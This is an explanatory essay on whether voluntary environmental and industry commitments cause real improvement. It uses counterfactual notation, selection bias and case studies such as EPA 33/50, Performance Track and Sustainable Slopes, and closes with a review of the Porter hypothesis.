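# Whether voluntary commitments change behaviour: comparing adopters with non-adopters

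## Voluntary commitments and how their effect is defined

A voluntary commitment is an organisation's promise to do more than the law requires. An organisation can make one alone or join a voluntary programme, an optional scheme with requirements for its members. Organisations that have done either are adopters; the rest are non-adopters. Voluntary programmes spread through environmental policy from the late 1980s. Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, counted 42 federal-level initiatives in the United States since 1988, and by 1998 more than 7,000 companies, local governments and other bodies had joined those run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone. More recently, AI developers have made voluntary commitments about the risks of their most capable models.

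Adopters of voluntary commitments often have better records than non-adopters. It is hard to tell whether the commitment is the reason, because that depends on what the adopters would have done without it.

### Four kinds of commitment

Governments run some programmes themselves. The EPA launched the 33/50 Program in 1991, asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals so that the national total would fall from its 1988 level by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. A company joined by writing a letter and, as Mazurek notes, could choose how much to cut. Nearly 1,300 companies joined, about 13 per cent of those eligible, according to EPA (1999).

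Trade associations write codes for their own members. The best known is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, which the American Chemistry Council runs in the United States. The Canadian version commits a company to know what it discharges, to monitor the discharges that need monitoring and to control them "when necessary". Harrison points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the code does not specify which discharges those are or how far to control them.

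A certified management standard comes from a standards body and is open to companies in any industry. ISO 14001, from the International Organization for Standardization, describes an environmental management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and check its progress. The company chooses the goals, and an outside auditor certifies that the system exists and works as the standard requires.

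Finally, a single company can make a commitment on its own. The magazine Resources gives the example of McDonald's replacing its foam burger boxes with paper packaging. Another example is an AI developer's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the developer will test for and what safeguards it will apply when they appear. The developer writes the framework and can amend it.

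The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses another classification, which Harrison follows. It groups codes, standards and company promises as "unilateral" programmes and adds a class of negotiated agreements, in which a government and an industry bargain over the terms. Negotiated agreements are close to regulation. They are often made under the threat of a law, and a few are binding contracts.

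When judging whether a commitment worked, what the company promised matters at least as much as who set the terms. A 33/50 pledge was usually about a quantity, the pounds of chemicals released. Responsible Care and ISO 14001 are about procedures. A frontier safety framework is also mostly about procedures, since it commits the developer to tests and safeguards rather than directly to reducing the harm they are meant to prevent. A company can follow a procedure faithfully without changing the outcome it was meant to improve.

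### Compliance, outcome and effect

People who ask whether a commitment "worked" may be asking about compliance, outcome or effect. Compliance concerns whether the company did what it promised. Outcome concerns whether the pollution, or whatever else the promise covered, fell. Effect concerns whether it fell because of the promise.

Even compliance can be impossible to check. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring. Where audits do take place, they may not measure outcomes. The Responsible Care audits that Harrison describes check whether a facility has every element of the management system in place, so a plant could pass while its emissions rose.

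Outcomes can also improve without compliance. Of the 779 companies in the 33/50 programme whose pledges the EPA could check against 1988, 593 met them. The other 186 missed theirs, but their combined releases were still 14 per cent lower in 1995 than in 1988. That fall had already happened by 1990, before the programme existed.

By contrast, the German cement industry made a commitment that it could meet in full without doing anything it would not have done anyway. In 1996, as part of a wider climate declaration by German industry, cement makers undertook to use 20 per cent less fuel per kilogram of cement in 2005 than in 1987, which meant reaching 2,800 kilojoules per kilogram. In *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, Böhringer and Frondel fitted a straight line to the industry's fuel use per kilogram from 1974 to 1995, which had fallen by about 20 kilojoules a year. Extended to 2005, the line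 gives roughly 2,780 kilojoules, so continuing the earlier trend would have been enough to meet the target.

Cement was the only industry in the declaration with enough earlier data for such a check, but there are signs that it was not unusual. The signatories had met most of their targets by 2000, five years early, which suggests, according to Resources, that the targets were not very ambitious. *German industry's voluntary commitment to reduce CO2 emissions*, an article in *Economic Bulletin*, likewise concluded that industry had offered no more than the existing downward trend in energy use would deliver.

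This does not prove that the pledge had no effect on cement. The pledge came from an industry rather than a single firm, and the data stop in 1999. Böhringer and Frondel could not reject the hypothesis of business as usual, but that does not establish it, since progress might have slowed without the declaration. A 20 per cent cut that ends at 2,800 kilojoules must start from 3,500, whereas the fitted line is at about 3,150 in 1987. Fuel use may have been unusually high that year. If instead fuel is measured differently in the pledge and the data series, the close match with the target is less convincing. The case still illustrates the difference between compliance and effect very well, because a report that the industry had reached 2,800 kilojoules would not show whether the pledge had saved any fuel.

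### The counterfactual

The extended trend line was an attempt to estimate the counterfactual, which is what an adopter would have done without the commitment. Statisticians have a compact notation for counterfactuals. Holland (1986) gave an influential account of the approach in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credited it to the statistician Donald Rubin. The symbols below are a common variant of Holland's.

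D equals 1 for a company that joins a programme and 0 for one that does not. Every company has two potential outcomes, whether or not it joins. Y1 is what its releases would be if it joined, and Y0 is what they would be over the same period if it stayed out. The effect of joining on a company is the difference, Y1 − Y0. When Y measures pollution, a negative effect is an improvement.

Anyone with good data can observe an adopter's Y1, but its Y0 is the counterfactual, which no one can observe because the same company cannot both join and stay out in the same years. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Even a perfect meter on every chimney would give only a more exact Y1 and no information about the adopter's Y0, which is why Böhringer and Frondel's paper is subtitled *Monitoring is Not Enough!* Asking the company does not settle the matter either, because it may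 not know what it would have done. Harrison also observes that a firm that joined to keep regulation away has a stake in persuading officials that it would behave well without being forced.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that no one can test directly. One is to assume that something stays constant, as a laboratory scientist does when taking yesterday's reading of an untreated instrument as valid today. The cement trend line relies on a looser version of this assumption, that a rate of improvement would have continued. That rate depends heavily on the starting year. In the same data, the average yearly gain in fuel efficiency is 0.63 per cent if the series begins in 1974, after the first oil shock, and about 1.3 per cent if it begins in 1960.

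The other way is to give up on the single company and estimate an average, using some companies to learn about others. For voluntary programmes the average of most interest is the effect on adopters, which statisticians call the average treatment effect on the treated:

E[Y1 − Y0 | D = 1] = E[Y1 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 1]

E stands for an average and the bar means "among", so the left-hand side is the average of Y1 − Y0 among companies that joined. The right-hand side is the adopters' average outcome minus the average outcome they would have had without the programme. The adopters' records contain the first term if the records are sound. Research designs for judging voluntary programmes differ mainly in how they estimate the second term.

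The effect on adopters can differ from the average effect over all companies, E[Y1 − Y0], which also covers those that declined. A programme might help the firms that chose it and do nothing for those that saw no use in it. Someone deciding whether to make a programme compulsory would want to know about both groups, but the effect on adopters is enough to judge whether it achieved anything among the companies that signed up.

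Any effect is also relative to an alternative, as Holland stresses, and here Y0 stands for the same world without the commitment. Harrison distinguishes this comparison from two others. The easiest measures change since a reference year, which assumes that adopters would not have changed without the commitment. The most demanding compares the programme with another policy, such as a regulation. A programme may improve on doing nothing but still achieve less than the law it helped to postpone.

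Additionality expresses the same idea as a share of a claimed improvement: it is the part that would not have happened without the programme. The idea is a familiar one in climate policy, where claims start from a baseline. The German Environment Agency's *Funding climate-friendly soil management* (2022) defines mitigation as the difference between baseline emissions and emissions after the measure, and notes that the baseline is usually a counterfactual scenario. Trouble begins when the baseline is a past year instead. Writing B for a company's releases in that year, the improvement it reports is

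B − Y1 = (B − Y0) + (Y0 − Y1)

The first bracket is the reduction that would have happened without the pledge, and the second is the additional reduction. Suppose a plant released 100 tonnes in the base year, pledged to halve that, and now releases 50. If it would have released 60 without the pledge, 40 of the 50 tonnes cut would have been cut anyway and 10 are additional. The plant has complied in full, but the programme caused only a fifth of the reported reduction.

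### Why voluntary joining makes the estimate harder

Suppose the EPA had chosen the members of 33/50 by lottery and every company had accepted the result. Apart from chance differences, members and non-members would then have been alike on average in size, technology, the cost of cutting releases and everything else that affects Y0. The non-members' average releases would have been a fair estimate of what the members would have released without the programme, and subtracting that average from the members' average would have estimated the effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this balancing of potential outcomes the fundamental benefit of randomisation.

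When companies choose whether to join, adopters and non-adopters are no longer balanced, because the reasons for joining are often also reasons for polluting less. A firm that has already ordered cleaner equipment has a low Y0, and it is more likely than other firms to have D = 1 because it loses nothing by signing a pledge to pollute less. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives marijuana as an example. Even if smoking it had no effect on longevity, smokers and non-smokers could differ in how long they live, because people choose whether to smoke and that choice may be related to other things that affect health. This error is called selection bias, and according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* it can be arbitrarily large when the choice is not randomised. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

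Giving each company a single Y0 also assumes that its outcome does not depend on whether other companies join. This may not hold for voluntary programmes. Non-adopters might reduce their pollution because they see a programme as a warning of future regulation, and Harrison thinks it conceivable that this happened with 33/50. If so, their outcomes do not show what would have happened without the programme, and comparing adopters with them understates its effect.

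When adopters have the better record, there are three explanations to test. The commitment may have worked, so that Y1 is better than Y0 for the companies that made it. Or the companies that joined may already have been better placed, in which case the gap between adopters and non-adopters is a difference in Y0 and would have existed without the programme. Or adopters' reported figures may be better than their true Y, even if no company lied. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is the US register of toxic releases, and the facilities it covers must report by law whether or not they join a programme. Harrison points out that these facilities may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new method of estimation can look like a cut in pollution.

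The explanations can also be true at the same time. For example, an adopter might report releases 30 tonnes lower than those of a similar-sized non-adopter. Equipment the adopter ordered before signing might account for 15 tonnes of the difference, a change in how it estimates releases for 10, and the commitment for 5.

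## Who joins, and how that distorts comparisons with non-adopters

Potential-outcomes notation can separate the effect of a commitment from selection bias. We assume for now that every company reports accurately, so the whole gap between adopters and non-adopters is real.

### Splitting the gap

Let Y now be the percentage by which a company cuts its emissions, so that a higher Y is better. Anyone with the figures can work out the average cut among adopters minus the average cut among non-adopters:

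E[Y1 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 0]

To get the effect on adopters, one would subtract their own counterfactual, E[Y0 | D = 1], instead. Subtracting that quantity from the gap and then adding it back changes nothing in total, but it splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (E[Y1 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 1]) + (E[Y0 | D = 1] − E[Y0 | D = 0])

The first bracket is the effect on adopters. The second is the selection bias, the difference there would have been between adopters and non-adopters if the programme had never existed.

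Suppose adopters cut their emissions by 30 per cent and non-adopters by 20 per cent. Very different facts about the adopters could explain the gap of 10 percentage points.

| | Adopters would have cut 28% anyway | Adopters would have cut 10% anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' actual cut | 30% | 30% |
| Non-adopters' actual cut | 20% | 20% |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Effect on adopters | 2 points | 20 points |
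| Selection bias | 8 points | −10 points |

The data are the same in both columns, but the programme did almost nothing in one and tripled the adopters' cut in the other. The effect could also fall outside this range. If the adopters would have cut 35 per cent without the programme, it reduced their cut by 5 points and the bias is 15 points.

Harrison argues that self-selection and poor data have led people to overstate what voluntary programmes achieve. But selection can also hide a programme's success, so a sceptic cannot simply discount every favourable result.

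A difference between members and non-members biases the comparison only if it is related to how firms would have behaved without joining. If firms with headquarters near Washington join more often, but would have cut their emissions as much as other firms without joining, their location does not bias the comparison.

### Why firms join, and which way each reason pushes

A firm with a good record may join a programme to show customers and officials publicly what it already does, and it needs to change little to meet the requirements. Its emissions would have been low anyway, so comparing them with those of non-adopters makes the programme look more effective than it is.

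A firm with a bad record may join a voluntary programme to share its reputation. When poor performers join disproportionately for this reason, economists call it adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people who most expect to make a claim are the keenest to buy a policy. Joining is most attractive to these firms where nobody checks what members do. This biases the comparison against the programme, so members can look worse than non-members even if joining improved them.

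Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared participants with non-participants in four trade-association programmes, including Responsible Care. They found that cleaner firms were more likely to join some programmes and dirtier firms were more likely to join others. Lenox and Nash linked the difference to sanctions, since dirtier firms cannot easily hide in a programme that can expel them. That explanation is plausible, but the four programmes differ in many other ways too. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care.

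*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, reports that joiners tend to be larger than non-participants, to release more toxic chemicals and to face more regulation. Regulators watch such firms most closely, so these firms have the most to gain from a programme that offers lighter inspection. This is not quite adverse selection, because a large plant can release more than a small one in total but less per tonne of output. Whether joiners count as "dirtier" therefore depends on whether the researcher adjusts for size.

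The choice of comparison group matters for a similar reason. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy. A study that compared companies under such a code with companies in general would therefore be comparing chemical plants, for example, with much cleaner businesses.

When adopters perform worse than non-adopters, the gap is as hard to interpret as when they perform better. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a news article on research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, reports that among more than 30,000 firms, those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7 per cent better than participants. If the two groups differed to begin with, the programmes could have made participants worse, attracted poor performers and had no effect on them, or helped poor performers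 but not enough for them to catch up.

Timing also produces bias. If a firm has already ordered cleaner equipment when it joins, its emissions fall after it signs, and the programme appears to have caused the fall. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* points to a related difference, that some firms have greater opportunities for reductions than others. If firms with greater opportunities join but would have taken them anyway, the bias again favours the programme. If they took the opportunities only because they joined, the reductions are a real effect, but firms without such opportunities could not repeat them.

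Other firms join after an unusually bad year. Suppose a plant's releases vary by chance around 100 tonnes a year. One year they reach 130, the local newspaper complains, and the plant signs up. The best forecast for the following year is about 100 tonnes whether it signs or not, but its record will show a cut of 23 per cent. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because the extreme was partly due to chance. Non-adopters that had an ordinary year show no such fall, so the comparison makes the programme look more effective than it is. German cement makers' progress would be overstated in the same way if their fuel use was unusually high in 1987, the baseline year for their pledge.

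### Levels and trends can mislead in opposite directions

Some studies compare how much adopters and non-adopters pollute, while others compare how much each group has improved. Selection can bias one comparison in the programme's favour and the other against it, even among the same firms.

In both rows below the programme has no effect at all. The figures are average releases in tonnes.

| Who joins | Adopters, before → after | Non-adopters, before → after |
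|---|---|---|
| Dirty firms with cheap cuts available | 200 → 160 | 100 → 95 |
| Clean firms with few cuts left to make | 50 → 48 | 100 → 90 |

When dirty firms join, they still release 65 tonnes more than non-adopters at the end, so a researcher who compares levels will conclude that the programme is useless or harmful. A researcher who compares changes will credit the programme with a cut of 35 tonnes, because adopters cut 40 tonnes and non-adopters cut 5. When clean firms join, the errors are reversed. The programme looks successful if the researcher compares levels, because adopters finish 42 tonnes lower, but it looks like a failure if the researcher compares changes, because adopters cut 8 tonnes less than non-adopters.

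The two biases are linked by simple arithmetic:

bias in the change = bias in the later level − gap before the programme

The bias is 65 − 100 = −35 for the dirty firms and −42 + 50 = 8 for the clean firms. Y is again tonnes of pollution, so a negative bias makes the programme look better than it is. The equation doesn't require the two biases to have the same sign.

Whether a study overstates or understates members' progress therefore depends on the trend in their emissions, so knowing whether they were clean or dirty when they joined is not enough to predict the error. There is much less evidence on trends than on levels, and the two programmes below show that even levels are hard to establish.

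### Ski areas with low grades

Sustainable Slopes is a voluntary environmental programme that the US National Ski Areas Association set up with federal and state agencies. Rivera (2011), in *Is greener whiter?*, traces it to a dispute over land in the late 1990s. The US Forest Service was then revising its plans for the national forests, where many western ski areas operate. One proposal would have barred ski areas from expanding in Colorado's White River National Forest, which contains Vail and Aspen. Rivera treats the creation of Sustainable Slopes as one of the ways the industry resisted.

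Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied which western ski areas joined the programme in its first years. Ski areas were more likely to join if they faced closer federal oversight and stronger environmental demands from state agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion. Participants also tended to have lower third-party environmental ratings. Rivera and De Leon blame the programme's design, which lacked specific standards, outside oversight and sanctions for poor performance. According to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*, they argue that a resort could therefore improve its green reputation without doing more than the law already required.

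This fits adverse selection well. A rating early in a programme's life mostly reflects what a resort was like when it joined, so the result does not show that joining made any resort behave worse or that the programme achieved nothing. We would also expect low-rated resorts among the members because the resorts with the largest expansion plans had the most to fear from the Forest Service, and so the most to gain from a greener image.

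Expansion also weighed heavily in the ratings, which came from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an environmental group that publishes yearly report cards on resorts. The researchers used its data for 2001 and 2002 because they could find no other third-party source. SAM Magazine's *Academics areas differ on sustainable slopes* (2004) reports that Geraldine Link, the ski association's policy director, objected that the grades rested largely on the coalition's own estimates of the impact of resort growth, whereas Sustainable Slopes was about energy, water, waste and transport. She added that the researchers had criticised the programme for lacking an independent audit while relying on unaudited data themselves.

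Link's first point is valid but limited. A resort could use less energy on every lift and still get a low grade for building a new one. But the coalition could reply that expansion into forest is the larger harm, and that a programme that leaves it out suits resorts that want to expand. The two sides disagree about which outcome Y should measure, and better statistics would not settle that.

The coalition may also have graded members and non-members differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green*, Link alleges that the coalition gave top grades to resorts that answered its survey and failed some that were in litigation with coalition members. Berman, speaking for the coalition, denies any bias and says the association discourages resorts from answering. Link denies telling members what to do, though she does "educate" them about the survey's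 bias. If not answering lowered a resort's grade and the association's members answered less often, participants would have received lower grades even if they performed no worse. Neither side's account establishes that this happened. Separating effect from selection bias would not reveal such a measurement error, because the method assumes the outcomes are accurate.

### What set Performance Track's members apart

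The EPA ran the National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 and called its members top performers. To join, a facility needed a clean compliance record, an environmental management system and goals that went beyond the law. In return, the EPA publicly recognised the facility and made it a low priority for routine inspections. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, the programme had 547 members when the agency closed it.

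Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no basis for the claim that the programme's members were top performers. The EPA had admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants (75 per cent) and had collected no comparable data on facilities that never applied. It could tell which applicants met its criteria, but not how they ranked in their industries.

Comparing members with rejected applicants, who also wanted to join, can still mislead if the screening process favours better performers. Among facilities that applied between 2000 and early 2004, those the EPA admitted had lower releases in the Toxics Release Inventory than those that were rejected or withdrew. The average difference was about three million pounds in two of three statistical models and about 850,000 in the third. The figures run from 1988 to 2002, so most of them predate the programme and cannot reflect any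 effect of it. The EPA's screening had selected applicants with lower releases, although it never used those figures as a criterion, so a later comparison with rejected applicants would have favoured members even if the programme had no effect. When Coglianese and Nash's team weighted releases by risk, or looked at discharges to water, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Comparisons with other facilities give mixed results. The EPA's Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, compared randomly selected members with the averages for their sectors. It found that 22 of 27 members had lower toxic releases than average, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records. The EPA took this to confirm that its members led their peers. Coglianese and Nash reply that being better than average does not make a facility a top performer, and that more than a third of the members examined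 had worse compliance records than average. The result on releases may be even weaker evidence, because if a few very large polluters pull up a sector's average, most facilities fall below it, and so would most members of a group picked at random.

A consulting firm working for Coglianese and Nash then ranked 129 members against all facilities in the Toxics Release Inventory, by pounds released and by estimated risk to health. In each ranking, 83 of the 129 were in the worse half. Neither ranking adjusted for size or industry, so a well-run large plant could do badly. The findings are compatible, since members may have been big facilities that polluted more than the typical American plant but less than the average for their own sector.

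Coglianese and Nash looked for what distinguished members by comparing a small set of participating plants with similar plants outside the programme, and by running a survey. They sent the survey to 3,346 facilities, which included every applicant and a random sample from four industries with many members. They received 678 completed responses, 153 of them from applicants. Among the matched plants, they found no significant difference in environmental performance or in commitment to managing it well, but the plants differed in how they dealt with outsiders. Managers at member plants valued telling people about their environmental work, while managers at the other plants, some of which could have qualified, saw joining as a costly distraction.

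The survey results showed the same pattern. Applicants rated the importance of government recognition at 3.8 on average, compared with 3.0 for facilities that had not applied, and they more often sought the opinions of community and environmental groups. Coglianese and Nash call the joiners "extroverts". The two groups rated the importance of exemption from inspections almost the same (3.23 and 3.22).

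The survey's applicants came from every sector, including government (the Postal Service had 37 member facilities when the programme closed), but its random sample came from four industries, so some differences between the groups may reflect differences between sectors. Response rates were also low, at 33 per cent for applicants and 21 per cent for the random sample. The more outgoing non-applicants were presumably more likely to reply, in which case the true contrast between the groups is larger than the measured one.

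Extroversion is much more likely to distort plants' reports about themselves than comparisons of measured emissions, because a plant that seeks publicity is not necessarily cleaner or dirtier than one that doesn't. Applicants rated their own environmental performance at 4.6 out of 5, against 4.2 for non-applicants, and claimed to go beyond the law in 4.7 areas out of nine, against 3.4. These reports may have been accurate, but plants that seek publicity will probably report more achievements, and there was no sign of a difference in performance between the matched plants.

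Three-quarters of applicants were also active in another voluntary programme, compared with 31 per cent of non-applicants. Any advantage that members had might therefore have come from one of those other programmes. The 31 per cent also means that many apparent non-adopters had adopted something else.

### Choosing the promise

Selection continues after a company joins, because many programmes let it choose what to promise. Performance Track members set their own goals, and the most common included using less water and energy and sending away less waste. These all save money, so non-members had reason to pursue them too.

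Suppose two food companies are alike in every way a researcher can observe. Each will reformulate three products this year whatever happens, one to reduce salt and the other to reduce sugar. The first signs a public pledge on salt. By the end of the year it has kept its pledge in full and cut more salt than the other company, although the pledge changed nothing. Matching the companies on size, sector and past record does not remove the bias, because it comes from the choice of pledge topic. A measure covering both salt and sugar would show equal progress, but programmes usually report progress on what their members pledged.

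Evaluators could examine this choice directly in England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership with business that the government launched in 2011. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and published plans for carrying them out and reports on their progress. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues used these documents in a set of evaluations, including *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015). They judged how likely it was that the deal had brought about the actions partners listed under each pledge. Most partners appeared to have committed themselves to things they were probably doing already.

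This method estimates additionality one promise at a time and does not require data on non-adopters. It uses the timing of a company's actions to infer what the company would have done without the pledge. If a supermarket was already labelling its drinks when it pledged to label them, the pledge did not start the labelling. The inference depends on documents that the companies wrote themselves and that may not say when an action began. Timing alone also cannot establish whether a pledge had an effect. A public pledge could keep a company from dropping a project it had already started, or lead it to extend the project to more products. And a company that signs in March and acts in June may have decided the previous autumn to act.

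## The Porter hypothesis: whether doing more than the law requires pays

Many voluntary pledges, such as the water, energy and waste goals of Performance Track's members, cover things that save money. If cutting pollution often pays, companies have a reason to go beyond the law even when nobody enforces their pledges. But they would have the same reason without a voluntary programme, unless they had not noticed the savings.

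In a short 1991 essay in Scientific American, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that well-designed environmental regulation spurs innovation that can offset the regulation's cost to firms. Economists have debated this claim, now known as the Porter hypothesis, ever since. Porter was writing about laws, which companies cannot opt out of, so the hypothesis needs some adapting before it applies to voluntary commitments.

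### From pollution to profit

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) sets out the argument in full, starting from the idea that pollution is waste. When solvent escapes up a chimney, the plant loses material it paid for, and it must handle, store and dispose of whatever it captures. Other costs are harder to see because they take the form of scrap, defects and interrupted production.

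Porter and van der Linde say companies overlook many of these savings because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. Their main example is the EPA's voluntary Green Lights programme. Firms that joined pledged to examine all their uses of electricity, and the agency advised them on efficient lighting, heating and cooling. Nearly 80 per cent of members' reported lighting projects paid back their cost within two years, yet Porter and van der Linde say the companies carried them out only after joining.

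Regulation can direct managers' attention to such opportunities. A new limit on discharges, or a duty to report them, gives a company a reason to re-examine its processes. Regulation also makes it more certain that an investment in cleaner production will be worth something, and it stops rivals from gaining an advantage by not investing while new methods are still costly. Porter and van der Linde think strict rules do this better than lax ones. A company can often satisfy a lax rule by treating its waste at the end of the pipe, whereas a strict one may force it to redesign the process.

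The redesign may then save enough to offset the cost of complying. When federal and state rules required Dow Chemical to close some of its wastewater evaporation ponds, the company changed how it cleaned hydrochloric gas, washing it with water before using caustic soda. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. Porter and van der Linde call such savings "innovation offsets". They accept that offsets do not always cover the whole cost, especially in the short term.

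Porter and van der Linde's broadest evidence comes from INFORM, an environmental research organisation that examined 181 measures to prevent waste at 29 American chemical plants. Only one raised net costs. For the 27 measures where INFORM could calculate a return, each dollar spent saved an average of $3.49 a year.

Selection affects these impressive figures too, because INFORM studied measures that plants had carried out, and plants presumably turned down many that looked expensive. The plants also cited waste disposal costs as a motive more often than regulation. So the study is good evidence that profitable ways to cut pollution exist, but weak evidence that typical cuts are profitable or that companies need regulation to find the profitable ones. Porter and van der Linde themselves say that even a long list of cases can't replace careful testing across many industries.

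### The weak, narrow and strong versions

The hypothesis is hard to test as a whole because it combines several claims. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions of it.

The weak version is that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. A firm that faces a new limit will look for cheaper ways to meet it, so research should increase after rules tighten. This does not mean that the firm gains. Let X be all the plans open to a firm, C the plans that a new rule still allows, and π(x) the profit from plan x. Since every plan in C is also in X,

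max π(x) over C ≤ max π(x) over X

If the firm was already choosing its most profitable plan, the rule can only leave its profit unchanged or reduce it. Any extra research the rule prompts helps the firm limit the loss.

The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis is that regulation stimulates innovation only when it sets an outcome and leaves the method to the firm. A limit on emissions should therefore lead to more innovation than a rule that requires particular equipment.

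The strong version of the Porter hypothesis holds that firms do not find or pursue every profitable opportunity, so they earn less than they could. A new rule can then lead them to products or processes that comply with it and also raise profits. This version matters most for voluntary programmes because it implies that companies could profit from polluting less than they now do.

### Why a firm might leave savings unclaimed

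Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in the same issue of the journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995). In their review of the debate, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Ambec, Cohen and colleagues say the central objection is that the hypothesis is inconsistent with economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profits. A firm that maximises profits would adopt a profitable innovation without a regulation to make it do so. Economists like to say that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground because someone else would already have picked it up.

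Palmer, Oates and Portney also thought the savings were small. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives their figures for the United States in 1992, when spending on pollution abatement and control was $102 billion and estimated offsets were less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde argue that studies of compliance costs tend to leave out the benefits of innovation, and that American rules at the time were badly designed to encourage it. Both points may be right, but the true offsets would have to be more than fifty times the estimate to cover the spending, so it is very unlikely that regulation as it then stood paid for itself overall.

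Ambec and colleagues describe several reasons why firms might miss profitable opportunities. One is that managers make the decisions, and their interests differ from the firm's. They may dislike risk, stick to familiar routines or put off anything that costs money now and pays off later.

Managers who procrastinate can pass up even a very good investment. Suppose new equipment costs 100 and saves 130 the following year, and a manager counts anything after the current year at only 70 per cent of its value. Buying now looks like a loss of 9, because the saving counts as only 91 (0.7 × 130). Buying next year looks like a gain of 21 (0.7 × (130 − 100)), because the cost is then discounted too. The manager therefore waits, and next year faces the same choice and waits again. A rule that requires the equipment this year leaves the firm 30 better off, ignoring interest.

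Head office and customers can also lack information. A division manager who knows the true cost of a cleaner technology may exaggerate it to get more money from head office. In one model that Ambec and colleagues describe, regulation reduces what the manager can gain by exaggerating, and the firm profits if it saves more this way than it spends on complying. Customers who cannot tell clean products from dirty ones will not pay more for the clean ones, so a reliable label can make an unprofitable clean product profitable.

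Another explanation is that firms learn from each other, which does not require anyone to have made a mistake. When rivals can copy a new process, the firm that develops it bears the cost but shares the benefit, so every firm invests too little. A rule that makes all of them adopt cleaner technology can leave them all better off, even if none would have gained by adopting it alone.

These arguments answer the charge of inconsistency, but they do not show that missed savings are common or large. Each depends on some failure besides the pollution itself, either inside the firm or in its market, and how often such failures occur is an empirical question.

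### What tests of the hypothesis have found

Jaffe and Palmer studied 24 American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They used each industry's compliance spending to measure how strict regulation was, and tested whether higher spending was followed by more research and development (R&D) or more patents.

When they compared industries with one another, those with higher compliance spending did less R&D. The relationship reversed when they used fixed effects, which here means looking only at changes within each industry over time. A 10 per cent rise in an industry's compliance spending was then associated with a rise of about 1.5 per cent in its R&D. The first result arose because high-technology industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control, a stable difference unrelated to how an industry responds to regulation.

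Jaffe and Palmer found no significant relationship between compliance spending and patents, even in industries that mainly patent new processes. That could mean the extra research produced little, but the patent data were crude. The patent office classifies inventions by technology, not by the inventor's industry, so a car maker's digital fuel-injection controller would probably count as an electronics patent. Counting all patents could also hide an increase in environmental ones. Jaffe and Palmer cite earlier work by Lanjouw and Mody, who found that patents on environmental technology rose a year or two after compliance costs did.

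The R&D result fits the weak version of the hypothesis. Jaffe and Palmer point out that it does not help decide whether the strong version is true, because the extra research might have been a creative response to regulation or an expensive diversion from more profitable work.

*Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009) tested all three versions of the hypothesis on the same data, a postal survey from early 2003 of about 4,200 manufacturing facilities in the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Hungary and Norway. Chief executives and environmental managers reported how stringent they found environmental policy, whether the facility had a budget for environmental R&D, and how the business had done over the previous three years.

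| Version | What Lanoie and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Environmental R&D budgets under strict and lenient policy | Facilities that found policy very stringent were more likely to have a budget, and those that found it lenient were less likely |
| Narrow | Budgets under different policy instruments | More likely where performance standards mattered to the facility; no significant link with prescribed technology or with environmental taxes |
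| Strong | Profits under strict and lenient policy | Facilities that found policy very stringent were less likely to report a profit |

Lanoie and colleagues find strong support for the weak version, qualified support for the narrow one and none for the strong one. Support for the narrow version is qualified because performance standards encouraged research but environmental taxes did not, even though taxes leave firms at least as free. They suggest that the taxes may have been too rare or too low to have an effect.

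The result for profits calls for some caution. A plant that is losing money may find the same rules more burdensome than a healthy plant does, so poor performance could explain why a plant reports strict rules, rather than strict rules explaining poor performance. When Lanoie and colleagues varied their measures, the negative link between stringency and profits or sales was sometimes not statistically significant, but it never turned positive. Only about a quarter of the facilities they approached replied, although a statistical check found no bias from non-response. Three years may also be too short for the learning that Porter and van der Linde expect to bring costs down.

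Studies of single industries have produced conflicting results. Lanoie and colleagues cite Berman and Bui, who found that oil refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air pollution rules. They also cite Gray and Shadbegian, whose work on American paper mills suggests that investment in cleaner technology displaced productive investment.

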